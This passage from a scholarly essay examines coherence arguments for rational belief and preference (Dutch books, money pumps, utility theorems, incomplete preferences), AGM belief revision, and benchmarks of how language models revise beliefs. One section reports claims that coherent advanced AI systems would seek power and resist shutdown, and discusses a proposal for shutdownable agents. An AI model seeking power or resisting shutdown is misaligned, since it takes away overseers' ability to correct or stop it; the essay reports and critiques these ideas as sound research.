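A second argument does not rely on bets or preferences. It uses the squared measure of inaccuracy from Staffel's result, known as the *Brier score*. Ann's score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether it rains or stays dry. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, it would be 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 in both cases. She can therefore tell, without looking at a forecast, that other credences would be closer to the truth.

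The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out the general theorem. For any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are more accurate however things turn out. No alternative to a coherent set of credences is at least as accurate in every case and more accurate in some. The theorem holds for any continuous measure of accuracy that is *strictly proper*, meaning that a coherent thinker always expects her own credences to be more accurate than any others.

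The argument depends heavily on the choice of measure. If we added up the gaps without squaring them, Ann's score would be 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. The coherent credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would also score 1, so they would have no advantage. Supporters of the argument have to explain why such measures, which are not strictly proper, are wrong.

The theorem is also a poor guide to repairing incoherent credences. In an example from Easwaran and Fitelson, a thinker knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Her Brier score will be 0.45 if it lands heads and 0.65 if it lands tails. The coherent credences that score better in both cases all put heads between about 0.53 and 0.57, which conflicts with what she knows. Keeping 0.7 and lowering the other credence to 0.3 would fit what she knows, but as with the Barcelona credences, changing only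 one of the two does not guarantee a better score. She has to use her evidence to decide which credence to change, because the theorem shows only that something is wrong with them.

Incoherence can also improve accuracy in strange situations. For example, a mind-reader might control whether a claim is true. If your credence is 0.8 in the claim and 0.1 in its negation, he makes the claim true, and your inaccuracy score is 0.05, where 0 is perfect. If you have any other credences, he makes sure you score at least 0.25. The theorem still holds, but only because it compares credences while keeping the facts fixed, whereas the mind-reader changes the facts depending on your credences.

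In the accuracy argument, unlike the betting argument, the fault lies in the credences themselves. The argument therefore applies only to states whose purpose is to be accurate. If Hofweber and colleagues are right that a model trained only to predict text has no such states, the argument gives that model no reason to be coherent.

### Planning to revise badly

Bookmakers can also exploit a person's plans for changing her mind. Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.5 that it will snow tonight, and a credence of 0.8 that the school will close if it does. But she plans to have a credence of only 0.6 that the school will close if she wakes up and sees snow. Using a method devised by the philosopher David Lewis, a bookmaker sells her three tickets tonight, at prices that are fair by her present credences:

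- for 40p, a ticket that pays £1 if it snows and the school closes
- for 40p, a ticket that pays 80p if it does not snow
- for 10p, a ticket that pays 20p if it snows

She has paid 90p. If it does not snow, she collects 80p and loses 10p. If it snows, she collects 20p on the third ticket. The first ticket now pays £1 if the school closes, and her new credence in closure is 0.6, so she is willing to sell it back for 60p. She receives 80p in total and again loses 10p. The loss is the difference between her two credences in closure multiplied by her credence in snow, (0.8 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.1. She would avoid this loss if she planned to *conditionalize*, which here means moving to 0.8 when she sees snow.

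The argument applies only to planned changes of mind. The bookmaker has to know tonight that Ann will move to 0.6. If she has no plan and simply finds herself at 0.6 in the morning, he cannot guarantee a profit. The argument therefore shows a conflict between her plan and her credences tonight, but leaves open whether rationality requires anything else of her over time.

Gallow showed in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that people who conditionalize can also face guaranteed losses when the things they might learn overlap. Suppose Ann is sure that it will snow, or the buses will stop, or both, and that a friend will report just one of these. Conditionalizing on either report will raise her credence that both happened. A bookmaker who foresees this can buy a ticket from her tonight that pays if both happen, and sell it back to her tomorrow at a higher price.

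A similar set of bets guarantees a loss to anyone who does not defer to the credences he will have later. David Christensen imagines a man who has just taken a drug that will convince him within an hour that he can fly. The man would be foolish to defer to that future opinion. A guaranteed loss over time therefore does not always show irrationality, and each such argument needs a further reason to think the agent is at fault.

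### Preferences that run in a circle

Arguments about preferences replace the bookmaker with a trader. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) begins with a job offer in 1955. The candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers C, an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays much more. He prefers B, an associate professorship at $5,500, to C, and A to B, because in each case the preferred job is more prestigious and pays only slightly less. The dean charges him $20 for each of three swaps, from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A. The candidate has then paid $60 to get back his original contract, and the dean can offer the same swaps again.

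A candidate who knows the dean's scheme in advance can avoid this. He sees that if he accepts B he will go on to pay for A, so he stops at C, having paid once for something he really does prefer to A. Gustafsson therefore describes a scheme that works on people who look ahead. The dean announces three offers:

1. You may pay $20 now to keep A, and I will make no more offers.
2. If you refuse, you may swap A for B.
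3. If you refuse again, you may swap A for C. If you refuse that too, you keep A for nothing.

The candidate reasons backwards from the third offer, where he would take C because he prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore really a choice between B and C, and he would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A less $20. He prefers A even at that price, so he pays $20 for a contract he could have kept for nothing.

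He could instead resolve to refuse all three offers and stick to that plan. Gustafsson rejects this solution on the principle that only the options still open to an agent should guide its choice. When the third offer comes, the candidate would have to turn down a contract he prefers merely because he had earlier resolved to. A defender of plans can answer that people who keep such resolutions end up $20 better off. How convincing the money pump is depends on which of these considerations seems stronger.

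Most people with circular preferences never meet a dean like this. Gustafsson assumes that if certain preferences would force someone to act irrationally in even one possible situation, it is irrational to have them in every situation. He does not argue that circular preferences are likely to do harm. Whether a person is rational should not depend on whom they happen to meet. A critic could compare circular preferences to an allergy to a food that nobody serves, which is a defect of a kind but gives the person little reason to seek treatment.

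### The utility theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent's preferences among gambles can be summed up in a single scale of utility if and only if they meet four conditions:

- *Completeness.* Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If the agent likes a first option at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, it likes the first at least as much as the third.
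- *Continuity.* If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when C is unlikely enough, and will keep B when C is likely enough.
- *Independence.* If the agent prefers A to B, it still prefers A when we mix both options with the same chance of something else.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. We can give A a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0. If the agent finds B exactly as good as a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of C, then B has a utility of 0.7. We can now predict its other choices. A gamble with a 50 per cent chance of A, a 30 per cent chance of B and a 20 per cent chance of C has an expected utility of 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.71, so the agent will prefer it to B.

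The theorem is not about losses, and it does not imply that anyone ought to meet its conditions. Money pumps are meant to show that people ought to, but *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) points out that there is no money pump for continuity. Someone who will accept no risk of C, however small, would pay a penny to escape a 10 per cent risk and also a penny to escape a risk of one in a million. This may be odd, but each payment removes some risk of C, so it is not a certain loss.

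The theorem also excludes no behaviour unless we limit how outcomes can be described. Bales imagines an agent that swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. Its preferences seem circular, but it may value a banana at the first swap, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, in which case it got what it wanted each time. We can fit a utility function to any agent, or even to a falling stone, by assigning positive utility to whatever it does and none to anything else.

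In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen argued that choices, unlike statements, cannot contradict each other by themselves. They conflict only given what the chooser is trying to do. For example, a guest who declines the last apple in a bowl might take one if there were two. This breaks a standard condition of consistent choice, because adding a second apple should not make the first one preferable to taking nothing. But the choices make sense if the guest thinks it impolite to take the last apple.

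Gustafsson replies that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. It is reasonable to care about being rude, so taking the last apple differs from taking one of two. It is presumably not reasonable to care whether one has a banana at the first swap or the second. This saves the money pump argument, but we then need a view about what is reasonable to care about before we can call any series of choices incoherent. Incoherent preferences are therefore harder to identify from outside than the inconsistency of the man who rejected all taxes but accepted income taxes, which we could see without any view about taxation. If a language model makes a series of swaps that returns it to where it started, this is evidence of incoherence only given some idea of the model's goals.

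### Options that an agent cannot compare

An agent that has to take one of two options may do so without preferring either or being indifferent between them, so having to choose does not make its preferences complete. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley imagines a woman choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she prefers neither, and the dollar does not change that, she has a *preferential gap* between them.

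*An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) cites the mathematician Robert Aumann's view that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" of the conditions, and represents an agent with incomplete preferences by a family of utility functions rather than one. Suppose the woman has two ways of valuing things. On the first, the album is worth 10 and the egg 5. On the second, the album is worth 5 and the egg 10. An extra dollar adds 0.1 on both. The egg with a dollar is therefore better than the egg alone on both valuations, so she prefers it. But the album is better than either of these on the first valuation and worse on the second, so she has no preference between the album and either of them.

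Thornley argues that she can avoid a money pump by never choosing an option that she likes less than one she has already turned down. Without this policy, if she owns the egg and the dollar, she might swap them for the album and then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but together they lose her a dollar. With the policy, once she has given up the egg with the dollar, she will refuse the egg without it. Given some assumptions, such as that she knows what offers are coming, the policy protects her from every money pump for completeness and never requires her to act against a preference.

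Gustafsson would object that once she holds the album, the dollar is a sunk cost and should no longer affect her choice. On his view she should have been more cautious and refused the first swap, since it could lead to something worse than she had and to nothing she prefers. He then describes a scheme that exploits this caution. Suppose that she owns the egg and that a dealer announces four offers, each of which she will hear only if she refuses the ones before:

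1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

She might accept or refuse the fourth offer, so at the third she should take the album to avoid the risk of paying a dollar more for it. At the second she might pay $2 or wait for the album, so at the first she should pay $1 to avoid the risk of paying $2. If she follows this reasoning, she pays $1 for an egg that she could have kept for nothing by refusing all four offers.

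Thornley's policy also defeats this scheme. If the woman has refused to pay $1, she will never pay $2, so she has no reason to pay anything. The dispute is therefore about whether options that an agent has turned down may influence its later choices. Thornley has the stronger case here. The candidate with circular preferences could keep to his plan only by refusing a contract that he preferred. The woman's policy only settles choices that her preferences leave open, and she loses nothing by following it.

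Gaps can also make a rational agent look irrational. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) warns that this happens when a test requires a preference between options that are not comparable. Suppose the woman picks the egg over the album on Monday, and the album over the egg plus a dollar on Tuesday. She also prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone. An observer who treated each pick as a preference would conclude that her preferences are circular, although both picks were arbitrary.

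### Whether artificial agents will become coherent

Writers on AI safety have used these arguments to predict how advanced AI systems will behave, which is a different question from what rationality requires. According to Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, such theorems show, broadly, that an agent whose behaviour fits no consistent ordering of preferences must be following a *dominated* strategy, meaning that some alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The argument is that if advanced systems avoid dominated strategies, they will maximize expected utility. Many writers add that such systems would probably seek power and resist being shut down.

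Thornley objects that no theorem establishes this. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is not about dominated strategies. The Dutch book theorem is about guaranteed losses, but it restricts only credences, not preferences. The complete class theorem connects dominated strategies with expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money pumps are meant to fill this gap, but they are arguments with disputable premises. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they cannot support those conditions if completeness fails.

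*A simple toy coherence theorem* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2024) proves a result for a simplified world in which the agent's actions fully determine what happens and only the final state has value. Suppose the agent can move from any state to any other at every step, but always stays where it is. Staying is the best policy from a given state only if that state is at least as good as all the others. Since the agent stays in whatever state it starts in, its policy can be the best one from every state only if all the states are equally good.

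This theorem is valid, but it relies on a stipulation about what the agent may care about. An agent that disliked moving, or that could not compare the states, might stay put without making any mistake. The theorem also supports only the modest claim that we can represent a system as maximizing utility. In a comment on *A simple toy coherence theorem*, a reader complained that people slide from that claim to the alarming one that the system works that way inside.

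Bales doubts that optimization, meaning the work and resources that developers put into making systems capable, would make those systems unexploitable. Majority voting can give a company's board circular preferences, just as it produced a circular ranking from Betz and Richardson's three consistent authors. Yet companies in highly competitive markets still vote this way. A weakness does no harm unless somebody is able and willing to exploit it, and fraudsters have easier methods, such as lying. Removing the weakness also takes effort that could go into improving other skills.

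A system with circular preferences might have a reason not to give its successor coherent ones. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and its successor reverses the last preference. The successor would then pay to exchange C for A, even though the original system prefers C.

Bales concludes that the risk of exploitation will push advanced systems towards coherence, especially in situations they often meet, but won't make them fully coherent. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, had likewise treated coherence arguments as identifying a pressure. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests that competition may select for agents that we can model as maximizing something, but counts the classical picture's assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback. Bales and Thornley disagree about completeness, since Bales suspects that the money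 pump argument for it succeeds when the aim is to model how AI will behave.

*Why Not Subagents?* argues that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments or modify themselves in ways that fill the gaps. Thornley replied in a comment that the argument covers only one choice rule, under which an agent rejects a trade if any of its utility functions ranks the new option below its current one. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* derives conditions under which agents with incomplete preferences avoid choices that foreseeably leave them worse off.

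In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes deliberately breaking the completeness condition by training artificial agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Such an agent could prefer doing its job well to doing it badly over the same period, but would have no preference between an early shutdown and a late one. Thornley still treats this system as an agent, since the proposal is about how to make an agent safe.

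### From exploitable to irrational to not an agent

Each of these arguments needs an extra premise to get from "exploitable" to "irrational". For Ann's bets, the premise is that her credences determine what she is willing to pay. For the dean's offers, it is that past resolutions should not affect present choices and that merely possible losses count. These premises are plausible in simple cases, such as a pair of credences that add up to 1.2 or a circle of three jobs, but much less plausible for an unproved theorem or for an egg and an album. A system can therefore be incoherent by the standard of expected utility without being irrational.

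These arguments give no support for concluding that an irrational system is not an agent, and some reason to doubt it. Gustafsson's money pumps are about "otherwise rational agents", who understand the dean's offers, predict their own choices and act on their preferences. The dean can trap the candidate only because the candidate knows which contract he wants from each pair and reliably acts on that preference. The dean could not exploit something without preferences, such as a toaster. If a money pump works on a language model for the same reason, that is evidence that the model has preferences, in which case it is irrational rather than arational. If the model's choices merely follow the wording of the offers, the losses do not even show that it is irrational.

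The utility theorem cannot separate agents from non-agents either. If we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, everything maximizes utility, including the stone. If we include only differences that it is reasonable to care about, many people fail the theorem's conditions, like the students who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Anyone who argues that incoherence destroys agency has to rely on an account of what beliefs and preferences are, such as Davidson's or Worsnip's.

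The arguments give some support to the idea that an agent should revise itself. Gustafsson keeps the candidate's preferences fixed throughout each scheme. A real candidate might complete one cycle of swaps, notice that he was $60 poorer and holding the same contract, and decide that prestige mattered less to him than he had thought. He would then lose only $60, whereas a candidate who could not change his preferences would keep paying for as long as the dean offered swaps. The inability to revise would leave him worse off, but at every swap he would still be choosing the contract he preferred.

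## What it takes to revise beliefs well

The job candidate who keeps paying the dean would do well to change one of his preferences, but the circle itself does not determine which one. Inconsistent beliefs raise the same problem. Peter Gärdenfors, one of the three theorists behind the AGM postulates, introduced it with an example about a bird in a trap. Suppose that a woman called Karin believes four things:

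- The bird in the trap is a swan.
- It comes from Sweden.
- Sweden is in Europe.
- All European swans are white.

She infers that the bird is white. Then she looks into the trap and sees that it is black.

Karin cannot consistently accept what she sees and keep all four beliefs. Dropping one or more of them would restore consistency, which gives her fifteen possible repairs. She could also weaken a belief, for example to "all European swans except this one are white". Logic gives her no reason to prefer any of these repairs to the others. If she was certain of all four beliefs, the Bayesian rule of conditionalizing does not help either, because her credence in a black bird was 0 and the rule gives no answer for evidence with credence 0.

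### The AGM postulates

The AGM theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets out in detail, represents a person's beliefs by a set *K* that contains everything that follows from it. Nobody actually believes all the consequences of their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading *K* as what the person is committed to believing. *Expansion*, written *K* + *p*, adds a claim *p* and removes nothing. *Contraction*, *K* ÷ *p*, removes enough that *p* no longer follows. *Revision*, *K* \* *p*, adds *p* and removes whatever stands in its way. The standard definition builds revision out of the other two:

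*K* \* *p* = (*K* ÷ not-*p*) + *p*.

Karin first stops believing that the bird is not black, and then adds that it is black. The main postulates for revision are these:

- *Success.* She ends up believing the news, that the bird is black.
- *Consistency.* Her new beliefs are consistent, unless the news contradicts itself.
- *Inclusion.* She believes nothing beyond what follows from her old beliefs and the news together. If she learns that the bird has a ring on its leg, she may not also start believing that it is ill.
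- *Vacuity.* If the news does not conflict with her beliefs, she keeps them all and adds it. A ring on the leg is no reason to doubt that the bird is a swan.
- *Extensionality.* Logically equivalent news has the same effect. "It is black and has a ring" should change her beliefs in the same way as "it has a ring and is black".

Inclusion and Vacuity barely constrain revision when new information contradicts old beliefs. Vacuity applies only when there is no conflict. Inclusion still applies, but it limits Karin only to what follows from her old beliefs together with "the bird is black". Because these contradict each other, every claim follows from them in classical logic. The postulates therefore leave her almost as free to choose a repair as logic alone did.

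Success is the most disputed of the five. It is reasonable when Karin sees the bird herself, but not when a practical joker tells her that the bird is blue. Some later theories therefore allow a person to reject news. In David Makinson's *screened revision*, for example, a person has core beliefs that are immune to revision and accepts only news compatible with them. This matters for chatbots, because one that always adopted the user's latest claim would satisfy Success even when that claim was false.

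### Ranking beliefs

Gärdenfors proposed that people should choose between repairs by how *entrenched* their beliefs are, giving up the least entrenched first. He thought that beliefs with more explanatory power should usually be more entrenched, so laws of nature should usually be more entrenched than single facts. Suppose Karin is surest that Sweden is in Europe, then that the bird is a swan, then that all European swans are white. She is least sure that the bird comes from Sweden, which she read on a smudged label. She should stop trusting the label, and she can then infer that the bird comes from outside Europe. A breeder who had raised the bird in Sweden would instead give up the generalization about swans, and both revisions would satisfy AGM.

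The exact rule is that when someone gives up *p*, another belief *q* survives only if "*p* or *q*" is more entrenched than *p*. Let *p* be "the bird is not black" and *q* be "it is a swan". Then "*p* or *q*" means "if the bird is black, it is still a swan". Karin holds this more firmly than she held *p*, so she still believes the bird is a swan. She does not hold "if the bird is black, it still comes from Sweden" more firmly than she held *p*, so she gives up her belief that the bird comes from Sweden.

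Keeping only the beliefs that rank above *p* would be simpler, but it would also discard unrelated beliefs that rank no higher. The encyclopedia's example is a scholar who believes that her car is parked outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. If she is surer about Shakespeare, then under the simpler rule, learning that someone else wrote the play would also make her lose her belief about the car.

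The ranking largely determines the result of a revision, but the theory does not supply it. In *From Doyle to AGM*, Almeida and Casals (2026) note that AGM offers little guidance on how to obtain a ranking from people or data. They add that exact revision is infeasible for large bodies of belief, since in the worst case it is about as hard as checking them for consistency.

### A reviser with no memory

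One way of revising beliefs satisfies all the AGM postulates but is obviously terrible. Karin adds news that fits with her beliefs, but when news contradicts them, she keeps only the news and what follows from it. After seeing the black bird, she no longer believes that Sweden is in Europe, that she has a brother, or that her taxes are due in May.

Good revision preserves the beliefs that the news gives no reason to doubt, but consistency does not require this. Karin's beliefs are consistent before the surprise, and she revises them so that they are consistent after it. She would therefore count as a rational agent if rationality only required keeping beliefs consistent by revising them when they conflict. Yet she would be much better off with an unresolved contradiction about one swan.

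Excessive caution can cause a similar loss. If Karin could not choose among the four repairs that drop a single belief, she might keep only the beliefs that all four preserve. Each repair drops a different belief, so she would lose all four beliefs. To prevent needless losses, Rohit Parikh and others have proposed additional postulates that protect beliefs on subjects unrelated to the news. These would save her belief about her taxes.

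### Repeated surprises

AGM has another gap, which appears when surprises follow one another. It specifies what Karin should believe after one piece of news, but not how she should then rank her beliefs when the next piece arrives. As *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update* (2023) explains, the postulates cover single steps and so permit unreasonable series of steps. In 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl added four conditions:

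1. *If the later news implies the earlier news, the earlier news makes no difference.* If Karin learns that the bird is black, and then that it is black with a red beak, she ends up with the beliefs that the second report alone would have given her.
2. *If the later news contradicts the earlier news, the earlier news makes no difference.* Suppose she washes the bird and finds that it is white and was covered in soot. She should then believe what she would have believed on seeing a white bird in the first place, including that it comes from Sweden.
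3. *If the later news alone would have made her believe the earlier news, she still believes it after hearing both.* Suppose an Australian ring would have convinced her that the bird was black. If she sees its colour first and the ring second, the ring should not make her doubt the colour.
4. *If the later news alone would not have made her reject the earlier news, it does not do so when it comes second.* The bird's colour is no reason to deny that it is female. If a vet has told her that it is, seeing that it is black should not make her deny it.

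These conditions rest on the idea that Karin ranks possible situations by how plausible they are. When she learns that the bird is black, the situations with a black bird keep their order among themselves, and so do the others. Only the position of one group relative to the other changes.

The reviser with no memory breaks the second condition. After seeing the black bird, Karin believes only that it is black. When she washes it and sees that it is white, this contradicts her belief again, so she now believes only that it is white and does not regain her belief about Sweden. Yi Jin and Michael Thielscher published this kind of result for a single reviser in 2007, and *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) found the same failure in groups of agents.

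The second condition can also require too much. Suppose the vet says that the bird is female and has a ring, and Karin then sees that it has no ring. What she sees contradicts the vet's statement as a whole, so the condition requires her to end up as if the vet had never spoken, with no opinion about the bird's sex. That is sensible if the vet was looking at a different bird, but not if the ring fell off. To tell which happened, Karin has to consider why she believed what the vet said.

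### Reasons for beliefs

The same issue arises with single revisions. Suppose that Karin and her colleague Bo both believe that the bird is white. Karin inferred it from the claim about European swans, while Bo found a white feather in the trap. Both then learn that some European swans are black. Karin should stop believing that the bird is white, but Bo still has the feather as evidence. To represent such differences, some theories replace *K* with a *belief base*, a list of the beliefs that a person holds independently and not merely as consequences of other beliefs.

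In 1979 Jon Doyle described *truth maintenance systems*, programs that record the reasons for each belief so that they can identify which beliefs to withdraw when an assumption changes. His *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government* (1987) proposed a machine that would govern its own beliefs, desires and intentions. It would treat steps of reasoning as actions and choose those with the best expected results. It would also choose its own "laws of thought", the rules that its automatic reasoning followed.

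Doyle knew that no machine could do all of this by calculation. A machine would need an enormous number of probabilities that nobody has, such as the probability that a gazelle has cancer. He also expected the machine's attitudes to conflict at times. Until it removed a conflict, it could act rationally only on some of its attitudes, and it would have to choose which. Doyle thus treated a machine with unresolved conflicts as an agent, even in this ambitious plan for self-revising machines.

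Doyle took the distinction between *implication* and *reasoning* from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Implication is a relation between claims. Karin's four beliefs imply that the bird is white whether or not she thinks about it. Reasoning is something she does, and it can end with her giving up a belief instead of adding one. So she does not have to accept a conclusion just because her beliefs imply it. Harman also pointed out that people need not clutter their minds with trivial consequences, such as "either the bird is white or Sweden is in Asia."

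AGM relates the beliefs before a change to the beliefs after it, but covers little about reasoning as an activity. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, adds that AGM leaves out anything that becomes true through the revision itself, such as the fact that Karin has changed her mind. AGM therefore does not address whether a reviser must understand that it is revising.

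### Whether a conflict settles which belief should go

Philosophers disagree about whether coherence ever requires a change to one particular attitude. The dispute is about what "requires" applies to. Let *B* stand for "Karin believes the four claims" and *W* for "Karin believes that the bird is white".

- *Narrow scope:* if *B*, then rationality requires that *W*.
- *Wide scope:* rationality requires that (if *B*, then *W*).

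Karin can satisfy the wide-scope requirement either by believing that the bird is white or by giving up one of the four beliefs. Under the narrow-scope requirement, she has to believe that the bird is white as long as she believes the four claims, even while she is looking at a black bird.

The narrow reading also has a problem with inconsistent beliefs. Once Karin has seen the bird, she has five beliefs that cannot all be true, and any four of them imply that the fifth is false. The narrow reading would therefore require her to reject each of the five on the basis of the other four.

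Narrow scope is more plausible for conflicts between judgement and intention. Suppose a man believes that he ought to stop smoking but does not intend to. He could restore coherence by deciding that smoking is fine, but this seems less rational than forming the intention to stop. Defenders of wide scope reply that a separate rule forbids basing a judgement on what one happens to intend. They also have a counterexample, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which Ava, an environmentalist, has come to believe that she ought to wipe out humanity. Under a narrow-scope requirement, she would have to intend to do it, but she would do far better to drop the belief.

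A wide-scope requirement, which rules out the conflict without specifying which belief should go, seems right for conflicts among beliefs. The evidence has to determine which one to give up. A test of good revision therefore has to check whether the evidence supported giving up that belief, as well as whether the contradiction is gone.

### Measuring revision in language models

Early research on belief change in language models concentrated on model editing, in which people alter a model's weights so that it gives a new answer. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argued in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that this is essentially belief revision and inherits its unsolved problems. They listed twelve problems, some of which concern whether models have editable beliefs at all. Most tests since then have put new information into the model's context window, without changing the weights,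 to see how its answers change.

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, tested how about thirty models revise their conclusions when given new information. In one problem, a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and she has one. The model concludes that she will study late. It is then told either that she will study late if the library stays open, which is supposed to cast doubt on the conclusion, or that she will study late if she has textbooks to read, which is not supposed to. Models that were better at changing their answers when they should were often worse at keeping them when they should. The scoring is debatable, because the conclusion still follows logically in both versions, and a model that applied strict logic would lose marks. The researchers based their scoring on how most people understand such sentences.

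*AGM-Bench* has a more formal standard. It tested seven models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on 2,400 artificial scenarios. All seven satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates, so they accepted the news and usually avoided contradicting it. But they systematically violated the postulates that the benchmark calls Inclusion, which it treats as a demand for minimal change, and Preservation, which it describes as the stability of unrelated beliefs. A model with this fault would accept that the swan is black and then also deny that Sweden is in Europe. (As the reviser with no memory shows, protecting unrelated beliefs from a surprise goes beyond what the original AGM postulates require.)

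Models did worse when they had to revise their beliefs repeatedly. They kept using retracted information and dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Models trained to reason at length did better than ordinary chat models on a single revision, but got worse faster over several. These results are some evidence that language models do restore consistency when their beliefs conflict. Their main weakness was in choosing which beliefs to keep.

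### When a reason is withdrawn

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested what happens when a belief loses one of its reasons, the situation Doyle's early systems were built to handle. In the simplest task, a model has to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. Every model chose correctly at first. The user then withdrew the statement that B had priority and asked again. B is still the right choice, because it has the highest score.

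The ten models were open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo families, with up to 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights). On average they got 46.7 per cent of such cases right. When the scores favoured someone else, so that the answer had to change, they got 93.1 per cent right. Letting them reason briefly before answering raised the lower figure to 74.5 per cent and left the higher one almost unchanged at 91.8 per cent.

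The models seem to have treated the loss of one reason for choosing B as a reason against choosing B. In some of the written reasoning, a model excluded the candidate who had lost priority and compared only the other two. Or the models may have taken the question as a hint, since people seldom withdraw a statement and ask again unless the answer is different. The pattern also appeared in two sets of logic problems, but in an event-tracking task the models did slightly better when the answer should stay the same.

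Instructing models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by only about 3 percentage points on average in cases where the answer should stay the same. Training on examples helped much more, but mostly on the same kind of task as the examples. *DeltaLogic* (2026), which makes small edits to the premises of logic problems, found that small models can also make the opposite error, keeping conclusions that the edit has undermined.

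### What training can change

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a test in which a program can calculate exactly what a model should believe at every turn. In one of its two tasks, the model has to work out a hidden rule about triples of numbers from a list of candidates. Suppose the candidates are "the numbers ascend" and "the sum is more than 10", and the model learns that 3, 8, 1 breaks the rule. The sum is 12, so only the first candidate survives. If the model later learns that this was a mistake and 3, 8, 1 fits the rule, it has to drop the first candidate and bring back the second. The other task is similar but concerns faults in an electrical circuit.

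A model can fail the test by changing its beliefs when new evidence adds nothing, by failing to change them correctly after a correction, or by changing them because of irrelevant remarks, such as an appeal to authority. One failure in three attempts counts as failing the problem. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, failed 47 per cent of the rule problems in which it should have kept its beliefs and 60 per cent of those with a correction. Detailed instructions on how to keep track of the evidence did not help, and the failure rate on problems with a correction rose to 69 per cent.

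The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it based on how much its list of surviving candidates overlapped with the correct list. Its failure rates on new rule problems fell to 6 and 8 per cent. On circuit problems, which the training did not include, they fell from 43 to 20 per cent and from 63 to 21 per cent. Irrelevant remarks also distracted the model much less, although the training contained none. Its scores on general tests hardly changed.

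Poor revision is therefore not a fixed feature of language models. But the training rewarded the model for producing the right list from the whole record of evidence, regardless of how it got there from its previous list. The result shows that a model can learn to believe what the evidence supports at each turn, but not that it does so by noticing a conflict in its earlier beliefs. The problems are also artificial, with a sharp line between evidence and distraction. In ordinary conversation, a user's annoyance may be a sign that the model has misunderstood something, and Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained to ignore such signals could become less responsive to legitimate feedback.

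Larger models did better in a pilot study of 135 rule problems with distractions. Qwen3.5-Plus made errors in 46.7 per cent of the problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 31.9 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 20.0 per cent. GPT-5.2 is the newest leading model in any of these tests of revision, and the stronger models that came after it may revise considerably better.

### Changing without new evidence

Opinions on morals and politics have no answer key, so it is harder to tell whether a model has revised them well. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views, gave them a task, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7 per cent of its stated views, DeepSeek-V3.1 44.4 per cent, and Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B about a quarter. The models'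 choices of action also changed, though not always to the same extent as their stated views. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, changed 40 per cent of its choices.

A change of mind after a debate may be rational. *BeliefShift* (2026), a test of how well models track a user's opinions, distinguishes *revision*, which is a response to new evidence, from *drift*, which happens without any. Changes of mind after a debate are difficult to classify this way, because a good argument can draw attention to something a model had overlooked without presenting new evidence.

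The reading experiments look more like drift. Models read long extracts from political books, such as *The Conservative Mind* and *Development as Freedom*, and then answered political questions again. Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27.2 per cent of the questions and GPT-5 on 13.5 per cent. These well-known books, or discussions of them, were probably in the models' training data, so the extracts may have contained little that was new. When the models instead searched for material on the topics, none changed more than 11 per cent of its stated positions, and GPT-5 changed only 1.7 per cent. A model that agrees with whichever book it has just read could have consistent beliefs after each book and still be revising them badly.

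## Whether an agent must recognise and repair its own conflicts

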